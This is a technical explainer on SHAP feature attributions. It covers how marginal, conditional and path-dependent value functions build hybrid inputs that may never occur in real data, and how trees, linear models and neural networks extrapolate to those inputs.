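# Why SHAP attributions can rest on implausible extrapolated predictions, and how to detect it

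## What SHAP computes

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It splits a prediction among the model's inputs, giving each a positive or negative number for its contribution. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the splitting rule in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Several researchers had already applied the rule to predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named it SHAP and introduced a faster way to compute it.

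The models covered here work on tables. Each row describes one case, say a loan applicant, and each column holds one feature, such as income, age or years at the current address. Training fits a function $f$ to many rows with known outcomes, and $f$ then turns any new row into a number, such as a price or a probability of default. A reader can follow the arithmetic of a linear model because each feature has a single coefficient. But the most widely used model types are tree ensembles (many decision trees added together) and deep neural networks. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, these carry out too many operations for anyone to read a feature's role off the parameters.

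An attribution, or SHAP value, belongs to one feature in one row, called the explained row. SHAP compares the model's prediction for that row with the base value, which is the model's average prediction over a chosen set of rows called the background data. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) uses the example of a model that predicts a person's probability of crashing a car. The attributions for one driver add up to the difference between that driver's probability and the average over everyone with a licence.

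### The Shapley formula

Chen and colleagues introduce Shapley's rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Any group of employees is a coalition, $S$, and $v(S)$ is the profit when exactly that group works. An employee's contribution depends on who else is working, so no single comparison can determine that person's pay. Shapley's solution was to add the employees one at a time, credit each with the resulting change in profit, and average each employee's credit over all possible orders.

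For a prediction, the features take the place of the employees. A coalition is now a subset of features held at the explained row's values while the others count as absent, and the value function $v$ gives each coalition a number, usually an average prediction. If $N$ is the full set of $M$ features, the attribution of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

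The bracket on the right is the change that feature $j$ makes on joining coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $M!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. With three features there are six orders. Feature 1 comes first in two of them and last in two, so the changes it makes on joining the empty coalition and on completing the full set each get a weight of 1/3. It comes second in the other two orders, once after feature 2 and once after feature 3, so the changes it makes on joining each of those features alone get a weight of 1/6 each. The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so ten features have 1,024 coalitions and thirty have more than a billion.

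Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole amount, $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. Symmetry gives equal shares to two players who make the same change to the value of every coalition that contains neither of them. The dummy axiom gives zero to a player whose arrival never changes a coalition's value. Additivity requires that if we add two games together, coalition by coalition, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

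Efficiency is easy to verify, and the verification turns out to be useful later. In any single order, the first feature contributes $v$ after one arrival minus $v(\emptyset)$, the next contributes $v$ after two arrivals minus $v$ after one, and so on. All the intermediate values cancel and leave $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. Every order has this same total, so the average over orders has it too. With no feature absent, $v(N)$ is simply the prediction $f(x)$. With every feature absent, $v(\emptyset)$ is the base value, written $\phi_0$. Hence

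$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j .$$

The tree-model explainer in the SHAP software package checks this sum by default. The check can reveal arithmetic errors, but it doesn't test whether the values $v(S)$ for the intermediate coalitions are sensible, because those terms cancel in the sum.

The axioms also constrain $v$ rather than the model itself, so two features that the model treats identically can receive different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider the model $f=x_1+x_2$ with two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. Suppose feature 1 equals 2 in 90% of rows and feature 2 equals 2 in half of them. For the row (2, 2), the attributions are 0.1 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree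 because a value further from its average moves the prediction further from the average prediction, and so should receive a larger attribution. Their interpretation seems better, since attributions are measured from the base value. But Sundararajan and Najmi also have a broader objection that is harder to answer. The uniqueness theorem applies once someone has fixed $v$, and it does not determine which $v$ to use.

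### Filling in absent features

The function $f$ needs a value for every feature, so "the prediction when only income is known" is undefined without a rule for filling in the other columns. That rule determines the value function, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution.

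The crudest rule takes all absent values from a single reference row, such as a row of zeros. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary this can be by explaining the same linear model's prediction for the same person twice, changing only whether "male" is coded as 0 or 1. With a reference row of zeros, the attribution of the gender feature is 0 under one coding and −10 under the other.

Averaging over many rows avoids dependence on any single one, and the usual way to do it gives the marginal value function:

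$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\,b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the explained row's values on the features in $S$, $\bar S$ for the absent features, and $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(K)}$ for the background rows. SHAP copies the explained row, overwrites the absent columns with the values from the first background row, and runs the model. It does the same with every other background row and averages the results. Each input built this way is a hybrid row. All its absent columns come from the same background row, so the relations among those columns are preserved, but any relation between them and the kept columns is lost. Attributions built on this rule are called marginal Shapley values, though some authors call them "interventional" or "off-manifold".

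The conditional value function pays attention to the features it keeps:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

This is the average prediction among cases that share the explained row's values on $S$. If $S$ contains only age, and the applicant is 22, the conditional rule averages over 22-year-olds, whereas the marginal rule sets age to 22 in every row and averages over all of them. Attributions from the conditional rule are called conditional, observational or on-manifold Shapley values. Their practical drawback is that the distribution of the absent features given the kept ones is typically unknown, so it has to be estimated (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026).

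The two rules agree when the features are independent. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) notes that fixing some features then leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. The 22-year-olds have the same spread of incomes and addresses as everyone else, so both formulas average $f$ over the same inputs. We should expect the rules to differ for a model that makes real use of dependent features. Sarpong and Commey say that the rules agree only under independence, which is strictly too strong, since a model that returns a constant gets zeros from both.

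The definition also depends on the background data, which supply the values of absent features. Replacing the full training set with a random sample of it only makes the estimate noisier, but replacing it with a few cluster centres changes the distribution of those values. This changes the value function, so the attributions estimate a different quantity. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) draws this distinction. The package documentation nevertheless suggests a clustered summary, or even a single reference row, for larger problems.

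### SHAP's definition and KernelSHAP's approximation

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation, then in the same paper replaced it with the marginal expectation in a step labelled "assume feature independence". They next replaced the average over the absent features' values with a single run of the model at those features' means, which is exact if the model is also linear.

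KernelSHAP, the paper's general-purpose algorithm, uses the independence step. Aas and colleagues divide the algorithm into two parts. The first keeps the number of coalitions manageable by evaluating $v$ on a sample of them, then recovers the attributions through a weighted linear regression. A larger sample reduces the error from this part. The second evaluates $v$ by averaging over hybrid rows, as in the marginal formula above. This average converges to the marginal value function, so if the features are dependent, no amount of extra sampling or background data can remove the difference between it and the conditional expectation in the definition. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) includes a table that pairs each method's stated value function with the one its algorithm approximates. The table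 lists KernelSHAP's stated value function as conditional and the one it approximates as marginal.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Aas and colleagues treat the conditional version as the true target and warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. Janzing and colleagues argue that the version usually treated as an approximation, which assumes independence, is the right quantity, and that the conditional definition is mistaken. Their causal argument is that a program's inputs cause its output regardless of how the real-world properties behind them are related, so one input's effect should be measured by setting it by hand and leaving the others unchanged. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops a conditional method but still describes the choice as "not a settled matter".

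In practice, the software often determines which rule is used. SHAP's KernelExplainer simulates a missing feature by substituting values from the background data, which is the marginal rule. TreeExplainer uses the marginal rule whenever the user supplies background data. Without background data, it follows the branches of the trees and weights each branch by the number of training rows that went down it. Two people can therefore report different quantities as "SHAP values" for the same tree model and row.

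### An example with two features

A courier firm's model predicts how many minutes a delivery will take on the stairs by multiplying the number of parcels by the number of floors. The background data are four past deliveries, written as (parcels, floors): (1, 0), (1, 4), (3, 0) and (3, 4). The two features are independent, since zero and four floors are equally common for either number of parcels. The explained row is (3, 4), for which the model predicts 12 minutes.

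| Features kept | Inputs to the model | Predictions | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0), (1, 4), (3, 0), (3, 4) | 0, 4, 0, 12 | 4 |
| parcels | (3, 0), (3, 4), (3, 0), (3, 4) | 0, 12, 0, 12 | 6 |
| floors | (1, 4), (1, 4), (3, 4), (3, 4) | 4, 4, 12, 12 | 8 |
| both | (3, 4) | 12 | 12 |

The base value is 4 minutes. Adding parcels first raises the value from 4 to 6, and adding floors then raises it to 12. Adding floors first raises it from 4 to 8, and adding parcels then raises it to 12. Parcels contribute 2 in one order and 4 in the other, so their attribution is the average, 3. Floors contribute 6 and 4, so their attribution is 5. The two attributions sum to 8 minutes, the difference between the prediction and the base value.

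The order matters here because the model multiplies features together. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's contribution would be the same in every order. Aas and colleagues show that this contribution equals the feature's coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, or coefficient × (value − mean).

The conditional rule gives the same result. The two past deliveries with three parcels have predictions of 0 and 12, which average 6, and the two with four floors have predictions of 4 and 12, which average 8. Both averages match the table.

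Every hybrid row in this example is also a real delivery, because the background data contain every combination of the two features. When features depend on one another, the marginal rule often produces combinations "that could never occur in reality" (*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 2026). The model still returns a prediction for those rows, with little or no training data to support it, and that prediction enters the attributions at full weight.

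## How SHAP builds inputs that never occur in the data

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of stroke from age, systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure during a heartbeat) and diastolic blood pressure (the lowest pressure between beats). The row being explained is a 30-year-old with a reading of 105 over 65, and one of the background rows is a 64-year-old with a reading of 180 over 110. For each coalition, SHAP takes the kept features from the 30-year-old and the rest from the 64-year-old, which gives eight inputs.

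| Kept features | Age | Systolic | Diastolic | Could this patient exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64 | 180 | 110 | yes, the background row |
| age | 30 | 180 | 110 | rare at this age |
| systolic | 64 | 105 | 110 | no |
| diastolic | 64 | 180 | 65 | unusual |
| age, systolic | 30 | 105 | 110 | no |
| age, diastolic | 30 | 180 | 65 | very unusual |
| systolic, diastolic | 64 | 105 | 65 | yes |
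| all | 30 | 105 | 65 | yes, the explained row |

SHAP calculates each of the eight values $v(S)$ by averaging the model's predictions for that coalition over all background rows. No step checks whether a combination could exist, so the patient with 105 over 110 counts as much towards the average as any other.

With $M$ features, only the empty and full coalitions are sure to give real rows. Each of the other $2^M-2$ coalitions combines feature values from two rows. With ten features and 100 background rows, a single explanation uses 1,022 mixed coalitions, which produce 102,200 hybrid rows.

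Many hybrid rows are harmless. A 64-year-old with a reading of 105 over 65 is an ordinary patient, because both pressures come from the same person. The impossible patients appear when a coalition includes only one of the two pressures, so the other comes from a different person.

### Why reweighting cannot avoid split pairs

Let $i$ and $j$ be two closely related features, such as the two blood pressures. A coalition that contains both $i$ and $j$ takes both values from the explained row, and a coalition that contains neither takes both from the background row. A coalition that contains exactly one of them takes one value from each row. Half of all coalitions split the pair this way, which is four of the eight in the table and 512 of the 1,024 for ten features.

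The attribution of feature $i$ is a weighted sum of differences $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, where $S$ doesn't contain $i$. There are two cases, depending on whether $S$ contains $j$:

$$j\in S:\quad \underbrace{v(S\cup\{i\})}_{\text{intact}}-\underbrace{v(S)}_{\text{split}}\qquad\qquad j\notin S:\quad \underbrace{v(S\cup\{i\})}_{\text{split}}-\underbrace{v(S)}_{\text{intact}}$$

Every difference therefore compares inputs that keep the pair together with inputs that split it. Swapping $i$ and $j$ gives the same result for feature $j$.

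Changing the weights cannot help, because the argument does not depend on them. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) studies a general family of attribution rules that multiply these differences by other weights, including the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally. If any rule in the family gives a tied feature a non-zero attribution, that attribution must come from differences with a split pair on one side.

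Splitting $i$ and $j$ also affects the attributions of other features. When SHAP adds a third feature $k$, the pair is already split if exactly one of $i$ and $j$ came earlier. This happens in a third of all orders, since each of the three features is equally likely to be the middle one. In those orders, both predictions that SHAP subtracts to get $k$'s contribution use a split pair.

SHAP's software package can group features by correlation and restrict the coalitions to respect those groups, which produces attributions called Owen values. If $i$ and $j$ are in the same group, SHAP adds them as a block when it computes the attribution of a feature outside that group. But to divide the credit between $i$ and $j$, SHAP still has to split them by adding one before the other. Only a single joint attribution for the pair avoids the split.

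A split row's realism depends on how far apart its two source rows are. For example, if two normally distributed features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the gap between their values in real rows has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If SHAP takes one value from the explained row (2, 2) and the other from a randomly drawn background row, the values differ by more than three of those standard deviations about 95% of the time, compared with 0.3% for real rows. Even when the explained row is at the average, (0, 0), the values differ by that much about two-thirds of the time.

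### Unlikely and impossible combinations

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, distinguish implausible combinations from physically impossible ones, such as a systolic pressure below the diastolic, and logically impossible ones, such as a birth date after the graduation date. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give more examples. A criminal defendant who is the youngest in the data and has the most prior arrests is extremely unlikely. Someone who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County is a contradiction. Their example of a hospital patient whose minimum oxygen saturation is above their average is arguably a contradiction too.

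A rule written before looking at any data can catch rows that are logically contradictory and, given enough subject knowledge, rows that are physically impossible. No such rule exists for rows that are merely unlikely. In Boston housing data, Mase and colleagues shuffle the crime rate against the share of large residential lots. Many of the resulting points have high values of both, which no real neighbourhood in the data has. Such a neighbourhood could still exist, and they point out that there is no reliable way to determine exactly where the support of a distribution ends.

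SHAP can easily build logically contradictory inputs, because many datasets store one fact in several columns. A model often receives a category such as region as 0/1 columns, one per region. Suppose the explained row is in the north, (1, 0, 0), and the background row is in the south, (0, 1, 0). Keeping only the first column from the explained row and taking the rest from the background row gives (1, 1, 0), which belongs to both regions. Keeping only the second column gives (0, 0, 0), which belongs to no region.

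Columns computed from other columns cause the same problem. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with two normally distributed features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and an engineered feature $X_3=X_1X_2$. If the explained row is (1, 2, 2) and the background row is (−1, 0.5, −0.5), keeping the first two features of the explained row gives (1, 2, −0.5), although 1 × 2 is not −0.5. The other five mixed coalitions also break the equation. This is expected with continuous features, because the valid rows form a surface and a hybrid row would land on it only by coincidence. The same would happen in a model that includes body mass index alongside height and weight.

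A correlation table would not reveal the problem in this example, because all three features are uncorrelated with one another if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent with mean zero. Checking pairs of values can also miss impossible inputs. An example in Mase and colleagues has three yes/no features for which every combination occurs except (1, 1, 0). Any two of those three values occur together in some real row, but SHAP can still produce the full triple from two valid rows by keeping the first feature of (1, 0, 0) and taking the others from (0, 1, 0).

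Features can also depend on one another because a physical process links them. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, study the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified three-variable model of convection that meteorologists use to study chaos. Its equations link the variables so closely that, after an initial period, the system's states trace a thin butterfly shape. A hybrid that takes one coordinate from the left wing and two from the right will usually fall outside that shape. Higgs and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast the system a short time ahead and explained its forecasts with SHAP. They warn that filling in features independently will typically create states off the butterfly, and that the same holds for most dynamical systems. They present this as a general property and do not count how many of their own inputs were affected.

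Their SHAP run replaced absent features with the system's mean state, but they note that a system may never reach its mean state. In that case, even the empty coalition, which normally consists of real rows, is artificial.

### What the general-purpose algorithms evaluate

SHAP's exact explainer uses full enumeration, running the model on every coalition with every background row. Its documentation recommends it when fewer than about 15 features differ from the background. The other algorithms evaluate fewer coalitions to save computation, but they build each input in the same way.

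KernelSHAP computes the two unmixed coalitions directly. By default, it then evaluates up to $2M+2{,}048$ mixed coalitions for $M$ features, each on every background row. This limit covers every mixed coalition for up to eleven features. With more features, KernelSHAP samples them. With 20 features and 100 background rows, one explanation uses up to 208,800 hybrid rows.

If the user summarises the background by cluster centres, as the documentation suggests, the rows that supply the absent values may also be artificial, because a centre averages each column separately. For the engineered feature above, the centre of (1, 2, 2) and (−1, −2, 2) is (0, 0, 2), which breaks $X_3=X_1X_2$ before any mixing.

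The permutation explainer starts from the background rows and switches all the features to the explained row's values, one at a time in a random order. It then goes through the same order in reverse. According to SHAP's documentation, each such cycle takes $2(M+1)$ evaluations on every background row, and one cycle gives exact values if the model's interactions involve no more than two features at a time. A tied pair is split after one of its features is switched and before the other is. This happens in at least one coalition in every pass, and on average in a third of them.

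A calculation with a single reference row, or baseline, still requires $2^M-2$ hybrids. Sundararajan and Najmi call this method Baseline Shapley. They also define a version that draws the baseline at random from a distribution and averages the resulting attributions. If the distribution is the background data, this gives the marginal Shapley values. An ordinary SHAP attribution is therefore an average of single-baseline attributions, one per background row. A user can calculate these separately to see which background rows contribute most.

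Most users don't choose among these algorithms. The SHAP package's main interface selects one by default (the "auto" setting), based on the model and the data. The standard tool for filling in absent features from a background table, which SHAP calls the Independent masker, keeps at most 100 background rows by default and draws a random subsample from any larger table. Anyone who wants to reconstruct the hybrid rows later needs that subsample. Since version 0.52, released in May 2026, the package logs a message when it subsamples, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026).

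### The two versions of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, the package's fast algorithm for tree ensembles, has an interventional version, which uses background data, and a path-dependent version, which does not. Since version 0.47, the package selects between them automatically. Explaining a probability or a loss, instead of a classifier's raw score, requires the interventional version.

*Interventional TreeSHAP* computes marginal Shapley values. It compares the explained row with one background row at each branching point of a tree. If both rows would go the same way, it follows that branch. If they would go different ways, it follows both and records that one branch requires the feature's value from the explained row and the other requires the value from the background row. This finds every leaf that any hybrid of the two rows could reach, and the algorithm calculates the attributions from the values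 in those leaves.

The result is the same as that of full enumeration over those background rows. But the algorithm never assembles the hybrid rows, so they would not appear in a log of the inputs sent to the model. To inspect them, a user has to build them separately.

Filom and colleagues prove that, under the marginal rule, a tree contributes nothing to the attribution of a feature it doesn't use. Taking two features' values from different rows can therefore change the attributions only through trees that use both features. In an Explainable Boosting Machine, a tree-based model in which each tree uses at most two features, separating two dependent features in this way has no effect on the attributions if no tree uses both.

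*Path-dependent TreeSHAP* needs no background rows and builds no hybrids. Where a tree splits on a kept feature, the method follows the explained row's branch. Where a tree splits on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of the training rows at that split that went that way. $v(S)$ is the weighted average of the leaf values reached in each tree, summed over the trees.

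Researchers disagree about what this average represents. Kumar and colleagues classify it as a conditional method. Mase and colleagues say it uses only observed data, and call it an equal-weighted average over the training predictions in all leaves compatible with the kept features. Filom and colleagues show that, in general, it estimates neither the conditional nor the marginal value function, even with unlimited data, because it depends on how the tree is arranged.

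For example, a small tree might predict body-fat percentage from waist and hip size, each either small or large. In the training data, 49% of people are small on both, 49% are large on both, and 1% have each of the two mismatched combinations. The tree predicts 15 for small on both, 30 for large on both, 5 for a small waist with large hips, and 40 for a large waist with small hips. The prediction being explained is for a person who is large on both, and the base value is 22.5.

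When the coalition keeps only hip size, the conditional average is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 30 = 29.5, because 2% of the training rows with large hips have a small waist. If the tree branches on hip size first, the path-dependent algorithm follows the large-hip branch, applies the same 2% and 98% weights, and also gets 29.5. If the tree branches on waist first, the algorithm chooses the weights before it uses hip size. Half of all training rows have a small waist, so it gives each waist branch half the weight and then follows large hips on both sides. The average is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 30 = 17.5, the same as under the marginal rule.

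| Method | $v$(waist) | $v$(hip) | Attribution of waist | Attribution of hip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marginal | 35.0 | 17.5 | 12.5 | −5.0 |
| path-dependent, waist first | 30.2 | 17.5 | 10.1 | −2.6 |
| path-dependent, hip first | 35.0 | 29.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| conditional | 30.2 | 29.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

The two trees make identical predictions for every input, yet hip size lowers the prediction in one explanation and raises it in the other. In each tree, keeping only the feature at the first split gives that feature's conditional value, while keeping only the other feature gives its marginal value. Kumar and colleagues' label therefore fits only half of the calculation.

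Mase and colleagues are right that the algorithm uses leaf values learned from training rows, but the equal weighting they describe would give 29.5 for hip size in both trees. With waist first, the actual algorithm puts half the weight on a leaf that only 1% of training rows reached. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem and attributes it to an implicit assumption that the features used for branching are independent of the others. Scott Lundberg, SHAP's lead author, told Sundararajan and Najmi in an email that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree", which may be the most accurate short description.

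In an example from Filom and colleagues, two trees again compute the same function, and standard training criteria rate their first splits almost equally, so training could plausibly produce either tree. The marginal Shapley values are the same for both trees, but for at least 27% of the data, the most important feature according to path-dependent TreeSHAP differs between them. Filom and colleagues note that the path-dependent value function reduces to the marginal one if the features are independent. If the features are dependent, path-dependent TreeSHAP avoids hybrid rows because it uses no background data, but it can still give rare combinations far more weight than they have in the data.

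## What models predict where they have no data

Training selects a function based on its errors on the training rows. Two functions that agree on all those rows have the same training error, however much they differ elsewhere, so the training data gives no reason to prefer either one. Held-out test rows don't help, because they are real rows too. Hybrid rows often fall where the two functions differ.

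The engineered feature $X_3=X_1X_2$ gives a simple example. Take any model $f$ and add a term that measures how badly a row breaks the equation:

$$f_c(x)=f(x)+c\,(x_3-x_1x_2).$$

Every real row satisfies the equation, so the new term is zero there and $f_c$ makes the same predictions as $f$ for any $c$. In the hybrid row (1, 2, −0.5), the bracket equals −2.5, so with $c=100$ the prediction is 250 lower than that of $f$. A flexible model can contain something similar by accident, and no accuracy test on real data would reveal it.

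Someone can also deliberately change what a model predicts where it has no data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work in which researchers took models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, and changed their predictions only at inputs unlike the data. The models still used only the sensitive feature for real people, but its attribution dropped to zero.

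Competing functions usually agree only approximately on the data. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a limit for this case. Suppose two candidates differ by a root-mean-square gap of $\varepsilon$ over the training distribution, and the data consist of $n$ rows with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For any procedure that tries to tell which candidate produced the data, including cross-validation, the lower of its two success rates is at most

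$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With 1,000 rows, a gap of 0.001 and noise of 0.1, the limit is 56%, barely better than a coin toss. If the candidates differ only on impossible rows, the gap is zero and the limit is 50% for any number of rows.

What a model predicts where it has no data therefore depends mostly on its form. Aguilar and colleagues trained several models on noiseless values of sin(*x*) between −π and π, and each fitted that interval to within 1%. Between π and 3π, a neural network's average error was 156% of the average size of the true values, and a sparse polynomial-type regression was off by more than 9,999%. The neural network was off by 0.3% when it received sin(*x*) and cos(*x*) as inputs instead of *x*.

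Those test points lie outside the training range, whereas in a hybrid row each feature stays within its range and only the combination is new. Models can still predict badly on such combinations. *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 grade-school maths problems into tables of inputs and answers, trained models on the rows with the lowest 80% of answers, and tested them on the rest. In 82% of the test rows, every main input was within its training range, but 96% of the answers were higher than any in training. The table gives the median $R^2$ on the test rows, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always predicting the average test answer.

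| Model | Median $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Random forest | −4.30 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | −4.06 |
| TabM (neural network) | −1.18 |
| Linear regression | −0.76 |
| Polynomial regression, degree 2 | 0.94 |

The polynomial did well because many of the rules are sums and products of a few inputs, which it can represent exactly. When a polynomial has the wrong form, its errors can be the largest of any model.

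### Linear models with interactions

A linear model without interactions extends a flat surface in every direction. If the true relationship is also linear, and the data determine the coefficients well, its predictions are accurate even for rows that could never occur. Correlation between features makes the coefficients harder to estimate. For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, sampling error in the slopes adds $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times as much variance to the prediction at the mismatched point $(a,-a)$ as at the matched point $(a,a)$. The ratio is 19 for a correlation of 0.9 and 199 for 0.99.

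Interaction terms can turn a small mismatch into a large error because they multiply it by another feature. Suppose a fitted model contains

$$10\,x_1x_3-10\,x_2x_3=10\,(x_1-x_2)\,x_3,$$

and the first two features have a correlation of 0.99, so that the gap between them in real rows has a standard deviation of about 0.14. When $x_3=1$, the two terms nearly cancel in real rows, leaving something like 1.4 in either direction, which noise can easily hide. A hybrid row with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=-1$ gets 30 from the same terms, or 60 if $x_3=2$.

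These products can grow without limit, and doubling both the gap and $x_3$ quadruples the contribution. Penalizing large coefficients reduces the risk but does not remove it. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) encountered this growth with a linear regression with pairwise interactions that fitted the real houses in the Boston housing data well.

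### Trees and forests

A regression tree sends each input to a leaf and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in that leaf. If $L(x)$ is the set of training rows that share a leaf with $x$, the prediction is

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x)\,y_i,\qquad w_i(x)=\begin{cases}1/|L(x)| & \text{if row } i \text{ is in } L(x),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A random forest averages many trees, so its prediction is also a weighted average of training outcomes. As *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out, the prediction therefore always lies within the range of those outcomes. This rules out absurdly large predictions, but the training rows in the average may be far from the input.

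In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) call the training rows that could share a leaf with a given input its "potential nearest neighbours". They illustrate the idea with two features between 0 and 1 that have a correlation of 0.9, so the data form a band along the diagonal. The outcome is $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ has no effect. They fitted a forest to 200 such rows and repeated this 100 times.

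A hybrid row at (0.9, 0.1) lies in an empty corner of the square. Each leaf is a rectangle that must contain some training rows, so a leaf that covers this corner can extend up the right-hand side to rows where both features are high, or left along the bottom to rows where both are low. Leaves that extend up predict about 0.9, which is correct, and leaves that extend left predict about 0.1. If a quarter of the trees have leaves of the second kind, the forest predicts 0.7. The low value of $x_2$ has lowered the prediction even though $x_2$ is irrelevant, and SHAP would attribute part of the change to $x_2$.

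The forests Hooker and Mentch fitted behaved this way. Inside the band, lines of equal prediction were close to vertical, as they should be when only $x_1$ matters, but outside it they turned diagonal. Almost any training row was a potential nearest neighbour of a point in the empty corner, whereas only nearby rows would have been if the data had filled the square evenly.

Boosted trees, such as XGBoost, add trees together instead of averaging them. Cheng and colleagues treat these models as unable to predict above the largest training outcome. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) is more careful and says that no such exact bound applies to a sum of trees. In practice, the training maximum still acts as a ceiling on predictions for inputs far above the training range, because those inputs fall into the outermost leaf of every tree.

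Predictions for hybrid rows can go above that ceiling or below the corresponding floor. Suppose two yes/no features occur in three combinations, with outcome 0 for (0, 0), 10 for (0, 1) and 0 for (1, 1). A boosted model whose trees each make a single split is a sum of one function of $x_1$ and one of $x_2$. After enough rounds of training, it fits all three outcomes by adding 10 when $x_2$ is 1 and subtracting 10 when $x_1$ is 1. For the missing combination (1, 0), it predicts −10, although no training outcome is below zero. This prediction does not distort the attributions, because no tree uses both features, but similar predictions from deeper trees can.

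Some forests are also unbounded by design. *Progression* (2024) compares an ordinary random forest, which predicts constants outside the training data, with a local linear forest, which continues along a straight line. The local linear forest was much more accurate in that comparison, but its predictions have no upper or lower limit.

### Neural networks

Many neural networks use ReLU units, each of which outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs. The whole network is therefore made up of linear pieces, and training fits them to the target only where there are data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) describe the outermost pieces as extending indefinitely in *Exactness at Inference*. They say that a ReLU network that has learned $x^2$ between −3 and 3 continues above 3 as roughly $6x-9$, so at $x=6$ it predicts about 27, while the true value is 36.

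Networks with other units extrapolate differently. When Rocha and colleagues fitted the same curve with sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, the network's predictions flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The predictions of a network with GELU units, which are common in current language models, kept growing on both sides. All three networks fitted the training interval almost exactly.

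Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. In their experiments, the predictions became nearly linear just outside the training data. The slope depends on the direction and on the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also prove that such a network can learn a linear relationship everywhere, given enough data covering all directions. But they warn that the data don't meet this condition when some combinations of features are missing, for example when every camel in a set of photographs is in a desert. Strongly dependent features leave similar gaps in tabular data.

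Small networks' predictions can also vary from fit to fit. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks, each with 20 hidden units, in the same two-feature setting as the forests. The standard deviation of the predictions across the networks rose sharply away from the diagonal band. The average prediction over all 100 was less of a problem, but someone explaining a model normally has only one network, and its attributions can reflect a swing in predictions that another training run would not reproduce.

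Larger networks sometimes do the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied image and text models on eight datasets and found that predictions often drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. They attribute the drift to the network's internal signal, which shrinks for unfamiliar inputs until the network's fixed terms dominate its output.

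Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between this and the growing predictions above to the type of network. Classifiers have bounded outputs, and normalisation layers limit the signal inside a network. A regression network with few inputs and no normalisation has neither restriction, and many models for tabular data are of this type.

SHAP would also be unreliable if predictions drifted to a constant. In the extreme case, a network would return the base value $\phi_0$ for every hybrid row from a mixed coalition. The coalition's value would then change only when the last feature joined. Each of the $M$ features joins last in the same share of orders, so every feature would get the attribution $(f(x)-\phi_0)/M$, however different their roles in real rows. Rocha and colleagues consider this kind of failure more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible, moderate prediction attracts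 less suspicion than an extreme one.

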